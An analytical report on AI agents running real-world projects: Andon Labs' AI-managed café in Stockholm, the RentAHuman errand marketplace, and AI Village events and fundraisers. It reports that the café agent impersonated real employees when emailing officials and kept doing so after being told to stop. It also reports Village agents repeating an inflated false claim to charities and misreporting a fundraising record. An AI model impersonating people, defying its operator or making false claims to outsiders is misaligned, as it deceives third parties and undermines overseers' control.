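Mona first turned the lease into a list of tasks in order of urgency, including food registration, the landlord's approvals and a deadline for a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which retells the lab's own post of 4 May. Business Today says the agent also filed the paperwork for food licensing and tax registration and arranged electricity and internet. Mona could do this paperwork only because Andon Labs was willing to be bound by it.

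Whether an agent can apply for a permit without help can depend on how the form is designed. Many Swedish online services require BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a particular person, but the police service that handles outdoor seating did not, so Mona could apply by itself. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's description of how Mona submitted a sketch of the street outside the café, which it had never seen. The police returned it for revision, and the revised application succeeded. A barista could have photographed the pavement in a minute, but Mona would have had to realise that it needed a photograph. Knowing which permits require a personal login would help a forecaster.

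Mona handled the alcohol licence worse. It emailed the licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human. After the lab told it to stop, it did it again under another employee's name. The AI Village agents had also used human-sounding names with venues in 2025, but they invented theirs, while Mona used the names of real people who could have been held responsible for what it wrote. An operator that takes this seriously will want to approve messages to officials, which makes the agent slower and less autonomous.

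The café has also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to the lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists this among examples of what agents now do without a human decision-maker. It's weak evidence for that, because Andon Labs legally employs the baristas and was watching their terms. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told the news agency AFP that Mona had set a good salary and that the lab would have stepped in otherwise, as reported in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* Unlike Luna, which had been too lenient with its staff, Mona asked too much of them. The same article says Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked a barista to pay for supplies himself.

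### Ordering for a kitchen it can't see

In its first weeks Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with a few tables. It ordered 120 eggs, though the kitchen has no stove, and then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

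Hanna Petersson told AP that the likely cause was the agent's limited context window, because Mona forgets placing an order once it drops out of the window. This fits the ten orders that Mona placed with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. A human manager might also forget an order, but would remember it on seeing the unopened boxes. Mona learns what is in the storeroom only if somebody tells it or it keeps an accurate list. The mistake with the eggs has a similar explanation, since anyone who had stood in the kitchen would know that it had no stove. Being unable to see the café doesn't explain the tomatoes, because Mona had written the menu and only had to consider what the tomatoes were for.

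Missed deadlines disrupted daily trade more than the gloves did. Mona missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times, and on some days the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona woke every half hour, so it had many chances to order before a daily deadline, but probably nothing prompted it to order at the right time, just as nothing had prompted Luna to draw up a rota. A scheduled reminder might have prevented most of these failures.

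To make up for them, Mona placed expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. This is probably the Sunday delivery that Nextgov/FCW describes, in which Mona overlooked that the driver had no door code or key. Mona also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

Mona also made extra work for suppliers, often sending them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part, and he wants a human to check any outgoing action that affects others. Suppliers can charge for late changes or drop a bad customer, but the police have to process any sketch they receive. Suppliers matter more to the agent's chances of success, because the café would have nothing to sell if its wholesaler stopped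 answering.

#### From too much food to none

After the switch to GPT-5.5, Mona became more careful. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, told Nextgov/FCW that Mona now double-checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. But on the day of the visit, the café had no buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable.

By November, Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether because pastries had gone to waste in the summer, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese summary of a reporter's visit. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Rubel Ali, a barista since April, said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out. The summary wrongly says the café started in June, so its other details may also be wrong, but the account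 is plausible because the café had already run short of food in June.

Some waste is normal in a well-run café. Suppose a bun costs 15 kronor and sells for 40. An unsold bun then loses 15 kronor, while a missed sale loses the 25 kronor of profit. If the chance of selling one more bun is p, ordering it pays when

25p > 15(1 − p), or p > 0.375.

A manager who follows this rule will throw buns away on more than half of all days. Mona seems to have aimed for no waste. One likely reason is that its records include the money spent on unsold buns, but not the customers who left because there were none to buy. A human manager behind the counter would see those customers leave. Mona would have to ask the baristas to count them, and then act on the count.

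Delivery fees weaken the case against Mona a little. Its ten orders of disposables each cost about 100 kronor ($11) to deliver. At that rate, the café would have to sell four buns at a profit of 25 kronor each to cover the delivery fee. With so few customers, daily fresh deliveries may not have been worthwhile. A barista could have bought a few buns from a bakery on the way to work, at the café's expense.

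### Where the money went

In its first two weeks, the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes these two deals, they account for more than a quarter of it. Mona deserves credit for negotiating both, but few ordinary cafés could sell either.

AP reported in May that sales had passed $5,700 and that less than $5,000 remained of a starting budget of just over $21,000. Headlines covering much the same weeks gave opposite accounts. PYMNTS described business as booming, while Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, described Mona as driving the café out of business and blamed needless supplies for the spending. AP's explanation, that much of the money went on one-time setup costs, is more convincing.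 If the $13,000 deposit came out of this budget, it took up more than half, and it isn't a loss if the landlord eventually returns it.

In June the screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting sum of 300,000, which Nextgov/FCW converts to about $28,000. That starting sum is well above AP's figure. Andon Labs may have added money in between, or one figure may exclude something, such as the deposit. The balance fell by another 715 kronor before lunch on the day of the visit. At that daily rate, the café would have run out of money in less than a month. It was still open in November, so the lab almost certainly added money or paid some of the bills itself.

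Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. The low revenue is more striking than the model's cost. At 60 kronor each, nine purchases bring in 540 kronor, a little over $50, and a human manager in Stockholm would cost several times as much per day. If Mona still runs every half hour, it runs 48 times a day whether or not anyone comes in, mostly while the café is closed. The lab could probably cut the bill by pausing it at night, but that wouldn't bring in customers.

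### Poor management or a poor site

AFP counted 50 to 80 curious customers a day in the spring. A fall to fewer than ten purchases is steep, even though several friends may share one purchase. The café didn't move, so its location can't explain the fall, but it may explain why so few other people replaced the curious customers. Business Today describes minimal signs that are easy to miss, and the visitor who wrote to Mona had walked past the entrance twice. The lab chose the site, so Mona isn't to blame for the quiet street, but a manager can order a better sign.

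Fading novelty is probably the largest cause, since many of the first customers came to see a café run by AI and had little reason to return. The season may also have contributed, because outdoor tables attract few people in Stockholm in November. The market is competitive too, and new cafés with human managers often lose money at first. But turning away hungry people at lunchtime is poor management in any market. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* lists opening hours of 11:00 to 17:00, which are probably also poor management because they miss everyone who buys coffee on the way to work.

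Andon Labs could separate some of these causes with data it already has. Comparing daily sales before and after Mona stopped ordering fresh food would give a rough idea of what that decision cost, especially if drinks sales fell along with food. Sales before and after the change of models would be less informative, because the novelty was wearing off at the same time.

To judge the agent itself, the lab would need to compare it with a human manager who had the same premises, budget, baristas and publicity. The two could run the café in alternate months, for long enough to even out the seasons. It would also help to test a person managing from home with only Slack, email and the sales figures. If that person also ordered too many gloves and missed the lunchtime customers, the problem would be managing a café remotely, and a camera on the shelves might help Mona more than a better model. If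 the remote manager did well, the problem would be the agent. Without such a comparison, the café's losses are good evidence that this agent managed fresh stock badly, but much weaker evidence of how many customers a competent manager would have attracted to the same street.

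## Marketplaces where agents hire strangers for single errands

The agents running the shop and the café employed people on shifts for months. Many offline steps are smaller, such as collecting a parcel or checking whether a shop is open, and an agent could pay a stranger to do one without dealing with that person again. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the website RentAHuman for this purpose on 1 February 2026. Hundreds of thousands of people have registered as workers, but humans rather than agents seem to post most of the jobs. The latest known total of completed jobs dates from March.

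### From request to payment

An operator connects its agent to the site through an API, which lets programs use a service directly, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models outside tools. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how the agent then hires and pays a worker. The agent searches workers' profiles by location and hourly rate. It can message a worker directly, or post a job with instructions and choose among the applicants. The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photo with a time stamp or location data. The site holds the payment in escrow until the agent accepts the proof.

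Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that the site adds an 18% fee to the price, so a $100 errand costs the client $118. Parolari (2026) points out in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* that a person can supervise the process and approve the payments. A completed job therefore doesn't show that an agent judged the proof that the work was done.

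Each stage can fail. The request may attract nobody. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a job offering $40 to pick up a package in San Francisco stayed open for days. It also reports that only a fraction of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed for payment, so an agent could easily have chosen a worker it couldn't pay. The instructions may be wrong about something at the site that the agent can't see. The photo may leave out what the agent needs to know, and the payment may not reach the worker after the job is done.

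One errand in March 2026 got through almost all these stages and still ended in a dispute. An agent called Klawfman offered $270 for someone to release a captive lobster into the ocean. Its human handlers said it made most of the decisions and chose the worker from dozens of applicants, according to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*. The worker, a content creator from Mexico, filmed everything from the journey to the release, but the handlers had to pass the pictures and video on to the agent. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that Klawfman announced it had released the $270 from escrow, while the worker complained that he had spent two days on the job and received nothing. The handlers said they had sent the money and suggested the site might be at fault. The errand succeeded, since the lobster was freed, but a worker who thinks an agent has cheated him is unlikely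 to accept its next job.

### Who posts the jobs

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides the best evidence on the site's first weeks. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 jobs publicly listed on the site. Two researchers independently judged whether each job posed a security risk, and they agreed closely (κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then sorted the risky jobs into six kinds of abuse, such as fraud with online accounts.

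The account identifiers show whether each job was posted through the ordinary web page, an API key or an MCP connection. The web page accounted for 204 jobs, API keys for 52 and MCP connections for 47. The last two channels are programmatic and together supplied 99 jobs, or 32.7% of the total.

Mehta and Deshkumar call the 32.7% programmatic share a lower bound. That is right for jobs posted by software, since an agent that controls a browser looks like a web user. But the share of jobs that an agent decided to post could be lower, because a person can write a job and send it through the API. They did find signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, and some jobs required workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. The programmatic share fell to 24.3% after the launch, probably because developers who had connected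 an agent to try the site lost interest.

More than nine in ten of these jobs allowed remote work, so most didn't require anyone to act offline. Some offered hundreds of places to people who would follow a social media account. The median price was $25 per worker, and over a third of the jobs paid less than $10. Only 37 jobs had the status "completed", and 35 of those listed no workers. Requesters can close a job themselves, so even this status is poor evidence that anybody did the work.

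A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), found more physical work. It collected 981 listings on 31 May, nearly all from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that advertised a real task. Of these, 48.5% required someone to act in the physical world. The site labelled 87% of the 779 as posted by a human and 9% as posted by an agent or bot.

We can't compare that 9% with February's 32.7%, because the 9% comes from the site's labels and the 32.7% from the channels used to post jobs. The labels also look unreliable. In February the site had labelled 300 of the 303 jobs as posted by humans, including every job from a programmatic channel. But Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings, so the labels are probably right for most jobs.

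Among the jobs labelled as coming from agents, 75% required physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled human. The difference would make sense if agents mainly pay for what they can't do themselves, but YeckehZaare treats that explanation only as a hypothesis, because the 72 jobs came from 20 displayed names and many were field research.

More than half of the 779 jobs had already been cancelled. YeckehZaare doesn't count these as failures, because a requester may cancel for many reasons, such as having found someone elsewhere. However, only 52% of the jobs showed any applications. Having many registered workers evidently doesn't guarantee that one of them will want a particular job.

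### Reporters and researchers as workers

Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, spent two days looking for work on the site in February. He first asked for $20 an hour and then for $5, and no agent contacted him at either rate. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what happened when he began applying for jobs. He got no reply about one that paid $10 for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Finally he agreed to put up flyers and took a taxi to collect them, but they weren't there. He earned nothing and had to pay for the taxi.

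His two days are better evidence of how easily a worker can find a job than of how easily an agent can find a worker. A surplus of people willing to work for $5 an hour should help an agent. But the flower delivery and the flyer job failed on the requester's side. Adi had a candidate in the right city who was considering the delivery, and it put him off by pestering him. The flyer job failed because nobody had checked that the flyers were at the pickup point, which one phone call could have settled. According to Becher, Rogers also concluded that people were closely directing some of the supposedly autonomous agents to promote their startups, so it is unclear how much of this the agents did on their own.

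Other people who tried the site themselves had no more success. A Hindustan Times reporter applied to describe the taste of cheese and had not been hired by the time she wrote *I applied to work for an AI*. One of the two researchers behind the February study applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The requester gained the follower but never accepted the application or paid. The Iranian lawyer who wrote JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) learned while registering that jobs were not available in his country.

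People did complete some errands. In autumn 2026, somebody earned $70 for standing in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". In fact, an artist named Peter Weiler had posted the job to try out the site. In Porto, somebody accepted €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it. Pérez Colomé reports both cases, which show that strangers will turn up for a simple paid task. They provide no evidence about agents, because Weiler posted the first job himself and the Porto listing had no stated purpose.

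All these testers were looking for work or, like Weiler, posting a single job. A forecaster would learn more from an agent that posted many errands and recorded how many were completed. At February's median price plus the current fee, 40 errands would cost at most about $1,180. If half succeeded, the margin of error would be around 15 percentage points, far more precise than anything published so far.

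### Registered workers and completed jobs

The number of registered workers grew from 392,000 on 11 February to about 590,000 in March. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Signing up is free, and many of these people probably registered out of curiosity.

According to Becher, Tani told reporters in March that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That is less than one job for every hundred people registered at the time. The total may also include many small online tasks. On the day of the February study, the homepage showed 12,049 "total bounties", which is exactly the number of worker places in the 303 jobs. If the company also counts each worker place as a completed job, a single social media campaign with 500 places could account for nearly a tenth of Tani's figure.

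Neither the homepage nor the October coverage gives a newer total, though completions may well have risen since March. Clubic notes that the profile counter doesn't show how many people have been paid. *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of the startup's investor Y Combinator, includes a company statement about collecting data for robotics firms and helping with a laundromat managed by an AI, but it gives no results for either. The homepage also promotes sign campaigns, user tests and design comparisons, which suggests that the company increasingly sees businesses run by people as its customers.

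RentAHuman's direct rivals have hardly any jobs. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had none and GoHireHumans had four. But an agent doesn't need a marketplace for agents. Luna, for example, found its painters and staff through Yelp and Indeed. For an ordinary errand, an agent with a phone and a payment card might do better to call a local courier than to post on RentAHuman.

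### One errand and many

A single errand avoids much of the difficulty of the events and businesses. It needs one person in one place, and a photo can often show whether that person did it. If the first worker drops out, the agent can usually hire another, and a mistake costs perhaps $25 instead of ruining an evening event. The worker is also paid, and so has a clearer reason to show up than the volunteers at a park cleanup did.

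Agents still have difficulty verifying that a job was done. A photo can show that someone held a sign on the right corner, but not that they stayed for two hours. Workers can also reuse an old picture or generate one. In YeckehZaare's sample, 57% of the jobs labelled as coming from agents required a photo, but only 3% required evidence of location. The agent then has to interpret the picture, which the agents at the San Francisco event did badly. An agent could ask for more evidence, such as a video with a landmark in view. Jobs that required more proof had slightly fewer applications, but the difference disappeared once YeckehZaare adjusted for how long each job had been online.

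Choosing how much to pay is also hard for an agent. Nobody collected the $40 package, while somebody in Porto accepted €9 for a job that took ten minutes plus the journey. An agent can raise its offer until someone accepts, if it has time to wait.

A higher price may not help if workers don't trust the requester. JURIST points out that an agent has no legal identity, so a worker may not know whom to sue for unpaid wages. According to Clubic, the site's terms partly address this by making the client responsible for the agent's actions and for paying the people it hires. That protects workers only if they can find out who the client is.

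Combining errands into a larger goal is harder still. If a goal needs six independent errands, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Hiring two people for each errand would raise the chance of success to 1 − 0.2² = 96% per errand and about 78% for all six. The second set of workers would cost only $177, at $25 each plus the fee. But errands often fail for a shared reason. Two people sent to collect the same missing flyers would both come back with nothing, and the agent would have to realise that its own plan was at fault.

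Hiring strangers can also defeat the purpose of some parts of a goal. An agent organising an event could hire one stranger to collect the cake and another to put up signs. But if it paid 50 people $25 each to attend, for $1,475 including the fee, it would fill the room without showing that it could organise an event people wanted to go to.

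## Where the projects succeeded, where they failed and how much people helped

Agents have been better at carrying out projects than at making them as large or profitable as intended. They held both events, opened both businesses and probably got a park cleaned. But 23 guests came when the agents wanted 100, and neither business had made a profit by autumn 2026. AI Digest reports that in a smaller project from September 2025, the Village agents needed 126 responses for an experiment on human trust and collected 39. They then found that they had never set up the conditions they wanted to compare.

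| Project and dates | Goal and target | Main models | Money | People from the operator | Outcome | Main interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity fundraiser, April–May 2025 | Raise as much as possible | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, others in turn | None known | None assigned | $1,984 | Viewers' advice; staff urged fewer documents |
| Story event, May–June 2025 | 100 guests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Someone to film | 23 guests | Staff suggested a park; viewers fixed links and forms |
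| Global Data Mosaic, August 2025 | Photos and readings from around the world | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | None known | Helpers on request | One photo, no data | A person found the working form link |
| Poverty project, October 2025 | Reduce poverty as much as possible | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and others | None known | None assigned | A website with no known users | None known |
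| Park cleanups, February 2026 | Get a park cleaned | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and others | None known | Helpers on request; none came | 13 sign-ups; one park cleaned, another probably | A volunteer's publicity |
| Charity fundraiser, spring 2026 | Raise as much as possible | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others | None known | None assigned | $510 | An enthusiast's advice |
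| Showcase, June 2026 | An event at a venue; no number set | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6, Claude Fable 5 | $1,000 | An organiser for a week | 15 guests | Operator's newsletter; prompts during the show |
| Shop, from April 2026 | Make a profit | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | $100,000 | Legal employer, permits, a main contact | Open, no profit by September | Lab prompted a dismissal and corrected weekend staffing |
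| Café, from April 2026 | Make a profit | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 and a later OpenAI model | $21,000 to $28,000, depending on the account | Legal employer, premises, an employee nearby | Open in November, few sales | Lab almost certainly added money |

### Breaking a goal into steps

Given an open goal, agents usually list sensible steps and then work hardest on the ones that don't need anyone's consent. The Global Data Mosaic is a good example because one of the agents also tried a much simpler request. In August 2025 AI Digest told the Village agents that they would soon be able to ask people for help in the physical world, and invited ideas. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, a model-written summary, the agents settled on a "One Photo Challenge", in which each person would take one photo in response to a prompt. The plan was feasible, but the agents spent hours designing a library of prompts,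 a system for curating the photos and a Twitter strategy.

By the next day, the photo challenge had become a data collection project. Participants would also report temperature, noise and air quality, but few people own an air quality meter. o3 made a Google form that only it could open, and the agents tried four links without finding one that worked for everybody. Meanwhile, the other agents wrote documentation, processing code and dashboard designs.

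AI Digest turned on the new tool the next day. Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately asked for someone to photograph their surroundings and received a picture of a flower garden. Within two hours a person called zak had found the right link to the form, but most of the agents couldn't type in it, apparently because of a fault in their browser. The agents had announced a launch date of 20 August, but AI Digest gave them a different goal on 18 August.

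Kozobarich blames the failure on the size of the plan, which grew as the agents called each other's additions "brilliant". The daily summary suggests that size mattered because the bigger plan needed a form, which never worked, whereas Gemini's request needed only a sentence. The agents couldn't have sent such a request before the tool was on, but once Gemini's had succeeded, they could have asked for ten more photos that afternoon.

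During the 2025 fundraiser, the Village's agents wrote so many documents and progress trackers that staff urged them to do something else, according to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*. Agents outside the Village have shown the same habit. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which AI agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. Agents probably favor documents because they can finish one within a session, while a message to a stranger may produce nothing for days.

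Agents do better when somebody else has already divided up the work. The café's lease set dates and amounts that its manager, Mona, could plan around, and Larissa Schiavo, the organiser assigned to the 2026 showcase, gave the agents two venues to choose from. On their own, agents tend to put off the steps that need other people. A forecaster following a project can therefore learn more from when someone outside it first commits to something than from the quality of the plan.

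### Handing steps to people

Some of the people who carried out offline steps were more able and willing than others to correct the agents' mistakes. Schiavo corrected the most. At 7:14 pm on the night of the showcase, a quarter of an hour after the official start, she asked the agents to put instructions for running the show at the top of her to-do list. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.8 added them, along with two cues for her to post. An experienced organiser could have run the show without them.

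A year earlier, as a volunteer, Schiavo had received a good short brief that accurately forecast 20 to 25 guests, but she had not received the detailed guide it promised. When the agents then proposed a follow-up event with cake, she offered to buy the supplies on their list and joked that she might have to bring napkins even if they forgot to ask for any. An event can go well despite large gaps in the agents' instructions if a helper is this willing to fill them.

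Paid employees also correct an agent, but they have the most reason to do so when its mistakes make their own work harder. A barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, wanted a proper fridge for the café's sandwiches, but Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate, according to Nextgov/FCW. He later pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed that the staff should stop making them ahead of time. The shop employee who kept arriving late had no such reason to tell Luna that it had stopped counting late arrivals.

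Volunteers can take over parts of the job that the agents have neglected. The volunteers for the Devoe Park cleanup chose noon as the time among themselves. The agents had given them a place and a cause but very little direction, and had no way to hold them to the plan if they changed their minds. That worked for a cleanup, which a few people can do in any order. It would be riskier for an event where a caterer and a speaker must arrive in sequence.

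A stranger hired for one errand depends almost entirely on the instructions. The request for a photo succeeded partly because the photo could be taken anywhere. The journalist who took a taxi to collect flyers found none at the pickup point and had no way to fix the plan. In such cases, someone at the location could usually supply the missing fact, such as whether a parcel has arrived or the driver has a key.

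Agents checked files much more carefully than they checked places. Fable read the event materials as a shy guest would and found where that guest would get stuck, but Mona didn't ask how a driver would get into the café at five in the morning, when it was locked. Schiavo filled this gap for the event by testing the room the day before the showcase. An agent could arrange a similar check by asking whoever is on site to confirm the important details before anyone else sets off.

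### Asking outsiders for money and attention

The charity projects show how much the agents relied on people already watching them. In their first weeks, in spring 2025, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the effective work, including setting up a donation page, writing a press release and tweeting regularly. A year later, newer agents with better websites and a promotional video raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders.

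AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop in donations mainly to a smaller following, since viewers had been the main donors in 2025. Viewers could no longer chat with the agents, and a fundraiser run by AI had lost some of its novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. Claude Opus joined a small blogging platform for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 barely reached ten followers, whereas Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

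The 2026 team also misjudged its target for a while. In *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, an agent posting as gemini-3-1-pro explained that it had mistaken $232, a figure from one agent's page, for the previous year's total. In earlier versions of the post, it had celebrated reaching $280. By the time it corrected the post, the agents had raised $320 from 12 donors. Believing they had already beaten the record probably made them less likely to look for new donors.

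The poverty project of October 2025 had no such following. The agents failed to promote their benefits checker on Reddit, and their emails to more than 50 charities got no useful reply. They also kept exaggerating their false claim that Heifer International had adopted the tool. Kozobarich found them telling prospects that Heifer's teams had used the tool to verify more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%. Any charity that asked Heifer about this would have stopped trusting the agents.

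The agents had sent about 60 messages to organisations that didn't know them, including the eight emails to venues earlier that year. The only reply they could negotiate over was a venue's quote of $7,500. The following month they sent more than 120 emails to promote a puzzle game, and AI Digest mentions only "some early engagement signals". These results are from old models, and AI Digest has since restricted unsolicited messages, so the Village provides little evidence on whether newer models would do better. Luna's painters aren't clear evidence that they would, because Luna was offering them paid work.

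### Why the projects fell short

False beliefs in agents' memory did the most damage in 2025, and newer models have reduced them. The 2026 showcase team, for example, didn't spend days on an invented contact list. But agents can still distort a note that began as true. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed agents repeating themselves on social media and noted which threads to avoid. When it later compressed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". The $232 record was a similar mistake, in which a partial figure became the total.

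Better models may help teams less than single agents, because teammates can copy one agent's error into their own notes. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which AI agents heard others argue for false claims about checkable facts and later remembered those claims as true. Larger context windows would help an agent keep more of the original evidence but wouldn't make it check that evidence. The Village agents already have a searchable history and often don't use it.

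Gates have become less of an obstacle to agents, mainly because operators have removed them. In 2025 Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot. In 2026 Luna had a phone and a credit card, and Schiavo provided a signature, which removed several gates. A better model can help mainly by recognising sooner that it needs a person.

Agents' knowledge of their physical surroundings has improved least. Three leading models failed to recognise a coat hanger in June 2026. Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* lists too many toilet seat covers and a lack of window displays among Luna's early mistakes. Someone walking past the shop would have noticed the bare window. Luna could have asked an employee for a photograph from the street, so agents could partly fix this problem by asking people for such information more often.

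Slow responses in live situations depend more on the software around a model than on the model itself. After the showcase, Kimi K2.6 concluded that it should never reorganise its memory during a live slot and should check the chat every 15 seconds. An operator could enforce both rules through that software. AI Village also says that its current agents often don't bother to read or act on incoming email, which is harder to attribute to timing. A caretaker's question about the key could go unanswered while the agent refines a schedule.

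To check whether its own software was limiting the agents, AI Village ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a system based on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It noticed no major difference in competence over four months. The comparison was informal and covered only one model, but the result makes it less likely that a different general-purpose system would prevent most of these failures.

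The agents showed poor judgement about when to press people, rather than a general reluctance to do it. Luna accepted months of lateness, yet an agent on RentAHuman sent one hesitant worker ten messages in a day, and Mona sent suppliers messages headed "EMERGENCY". Newer models seem more willing to make demands. After the café switched to GPT-5.5, Mona started asking whether the staff had tried to sell customers something extra. Being more demanding could help with an employee who is always late, but it could drive away a volunteer.

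Better models have reduced weak demand less than any other failure except poor sight. Donations, event attendance and café sales were lower in the later period. The agents could have chosen a more distinctive event or kept fresh food on the menu, but a skilled organiser would also have lost some demand as people's curiosity faded.

Changes in set-up make all these comparisons less certain. For example, the office shop improved in its second phase, but Anthropic had changed the model and the tools and rewritten the instructions, so any of the three could be the cause.

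### Would the goal have been met without the help?

A simple way to judge how much an intervention mattered is to ask whether the agents would still have met the goal in the remaining time without it, if everything else had stayed the same. The answer depends on the goal's wording. The 2025 story event missed its target of 100 guests even with all the help it got. If the goal had been just to hold an event, the staff's suggestion to use a park would probably have been decisive, because only eight days remained.

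The agents had found Schiavo themselves, so her help with that event wasn't an intervention. Without her, one of the two other volunteers could have read the story aloud, though probably to a smaller audience.

The 2026 showcase would still have happened if any single intervention had been removed. Without AI Digest's newsletter, fewer people would have signed up, and without Schiavo's prompts, the programme would have had longer silences. But if AI Digest had not assigned her, the agents would have had nobody to sign the rental agreement or test the room. A forecaster should also ask what would have happened without what the operator supplied at the start, because the next agent may not get the same help.

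The test gives mixed results for the businesses. If the lab hadn't asked about the late employee, Luna would still have kept the shop open and missed its profit target. Luna couldn't have employed anyone without a company to act as the legal employer. The café would probably have closed during the summer if the lab hadn't covered its costs.

The park cleanup was the project most likely to have succeeded with less help. If Alice, the volunteer who publicised it on Tumblr, had never written to the agents, the cleanup at Devoe Park would have lost her group of four and perhaps others who heard about it from her. Up to six volunteers would have remained, which was more than the goal required. The agents deserve the most credit for this project because its goal was so easy to meet.

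The two fundraisers come close to a real version of the test, since viewers could help the agents in the chat only during the first. But the fundraisers also differed in novelty and in which models took part, so the loss of that help can't explain the whole fall in donations.

The test is hard to apply partly because helpers often act before anyone can see whether the agents would recover without help. For example, if no viewer had offered to phone the library in 2025, the agents might have found its online booking page themselves or kept trying to open phone accounts.

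Some human involvement also hindered the agents. AI Village mentions viewers who asked them for emails about budgies or encouraged them to look at pictures of cats. A log of human involvement should include the time lost to such distractions, because listing only useful interventions would make the agents seem more dependent on people than they were.

### How representative the projects are

AI Digest and Andon Labs chose these projects because they expected to learn something or to interest an audience, so they had no particular reason to pick ones likely to succeed. AI Digest publishes a summary of each Village goal, including the failures, so its record is less selective than a company's list of successful customers. According to PYMNTS, Andon Labs calls the café a controlled environment for finding out how AI fails, so the lab has a reason to report failures. But Slashdot reported in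 September that the lab was opening up its platform, so it also has a product to advertise.

The projects also had unusual audiences. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) describes "AI-obsessed tourists" as the shop's most likely source of revenue. AI Digest had a mailing list before its agents invited anyone, which an agent working for an unknown local club would not have. Manifund's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* (2025), a fundraising page, puts the list at about 15,000 subscribers. If the list was still that size in June 2026, one sign-up for every 400 subscribers would account for all 37 sign-ups the showcase had after the newsletter went out.

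The operators' rules have the opposite effect, since a club's agent might be free to contact strangers. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so a forecaster shouldn't discount every result just because the audience was unusual.

Much of the evidence also comes from the operators or from AI models. Claude models wrote many of AI Digest's summaries, often about the work of other Claude models, so any praise in them deserves some caution. Andon Labs had ten employees, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026), which limits how much hidden help they could have given the businesses. They probably weren't directing a shop and a café hour by hour.

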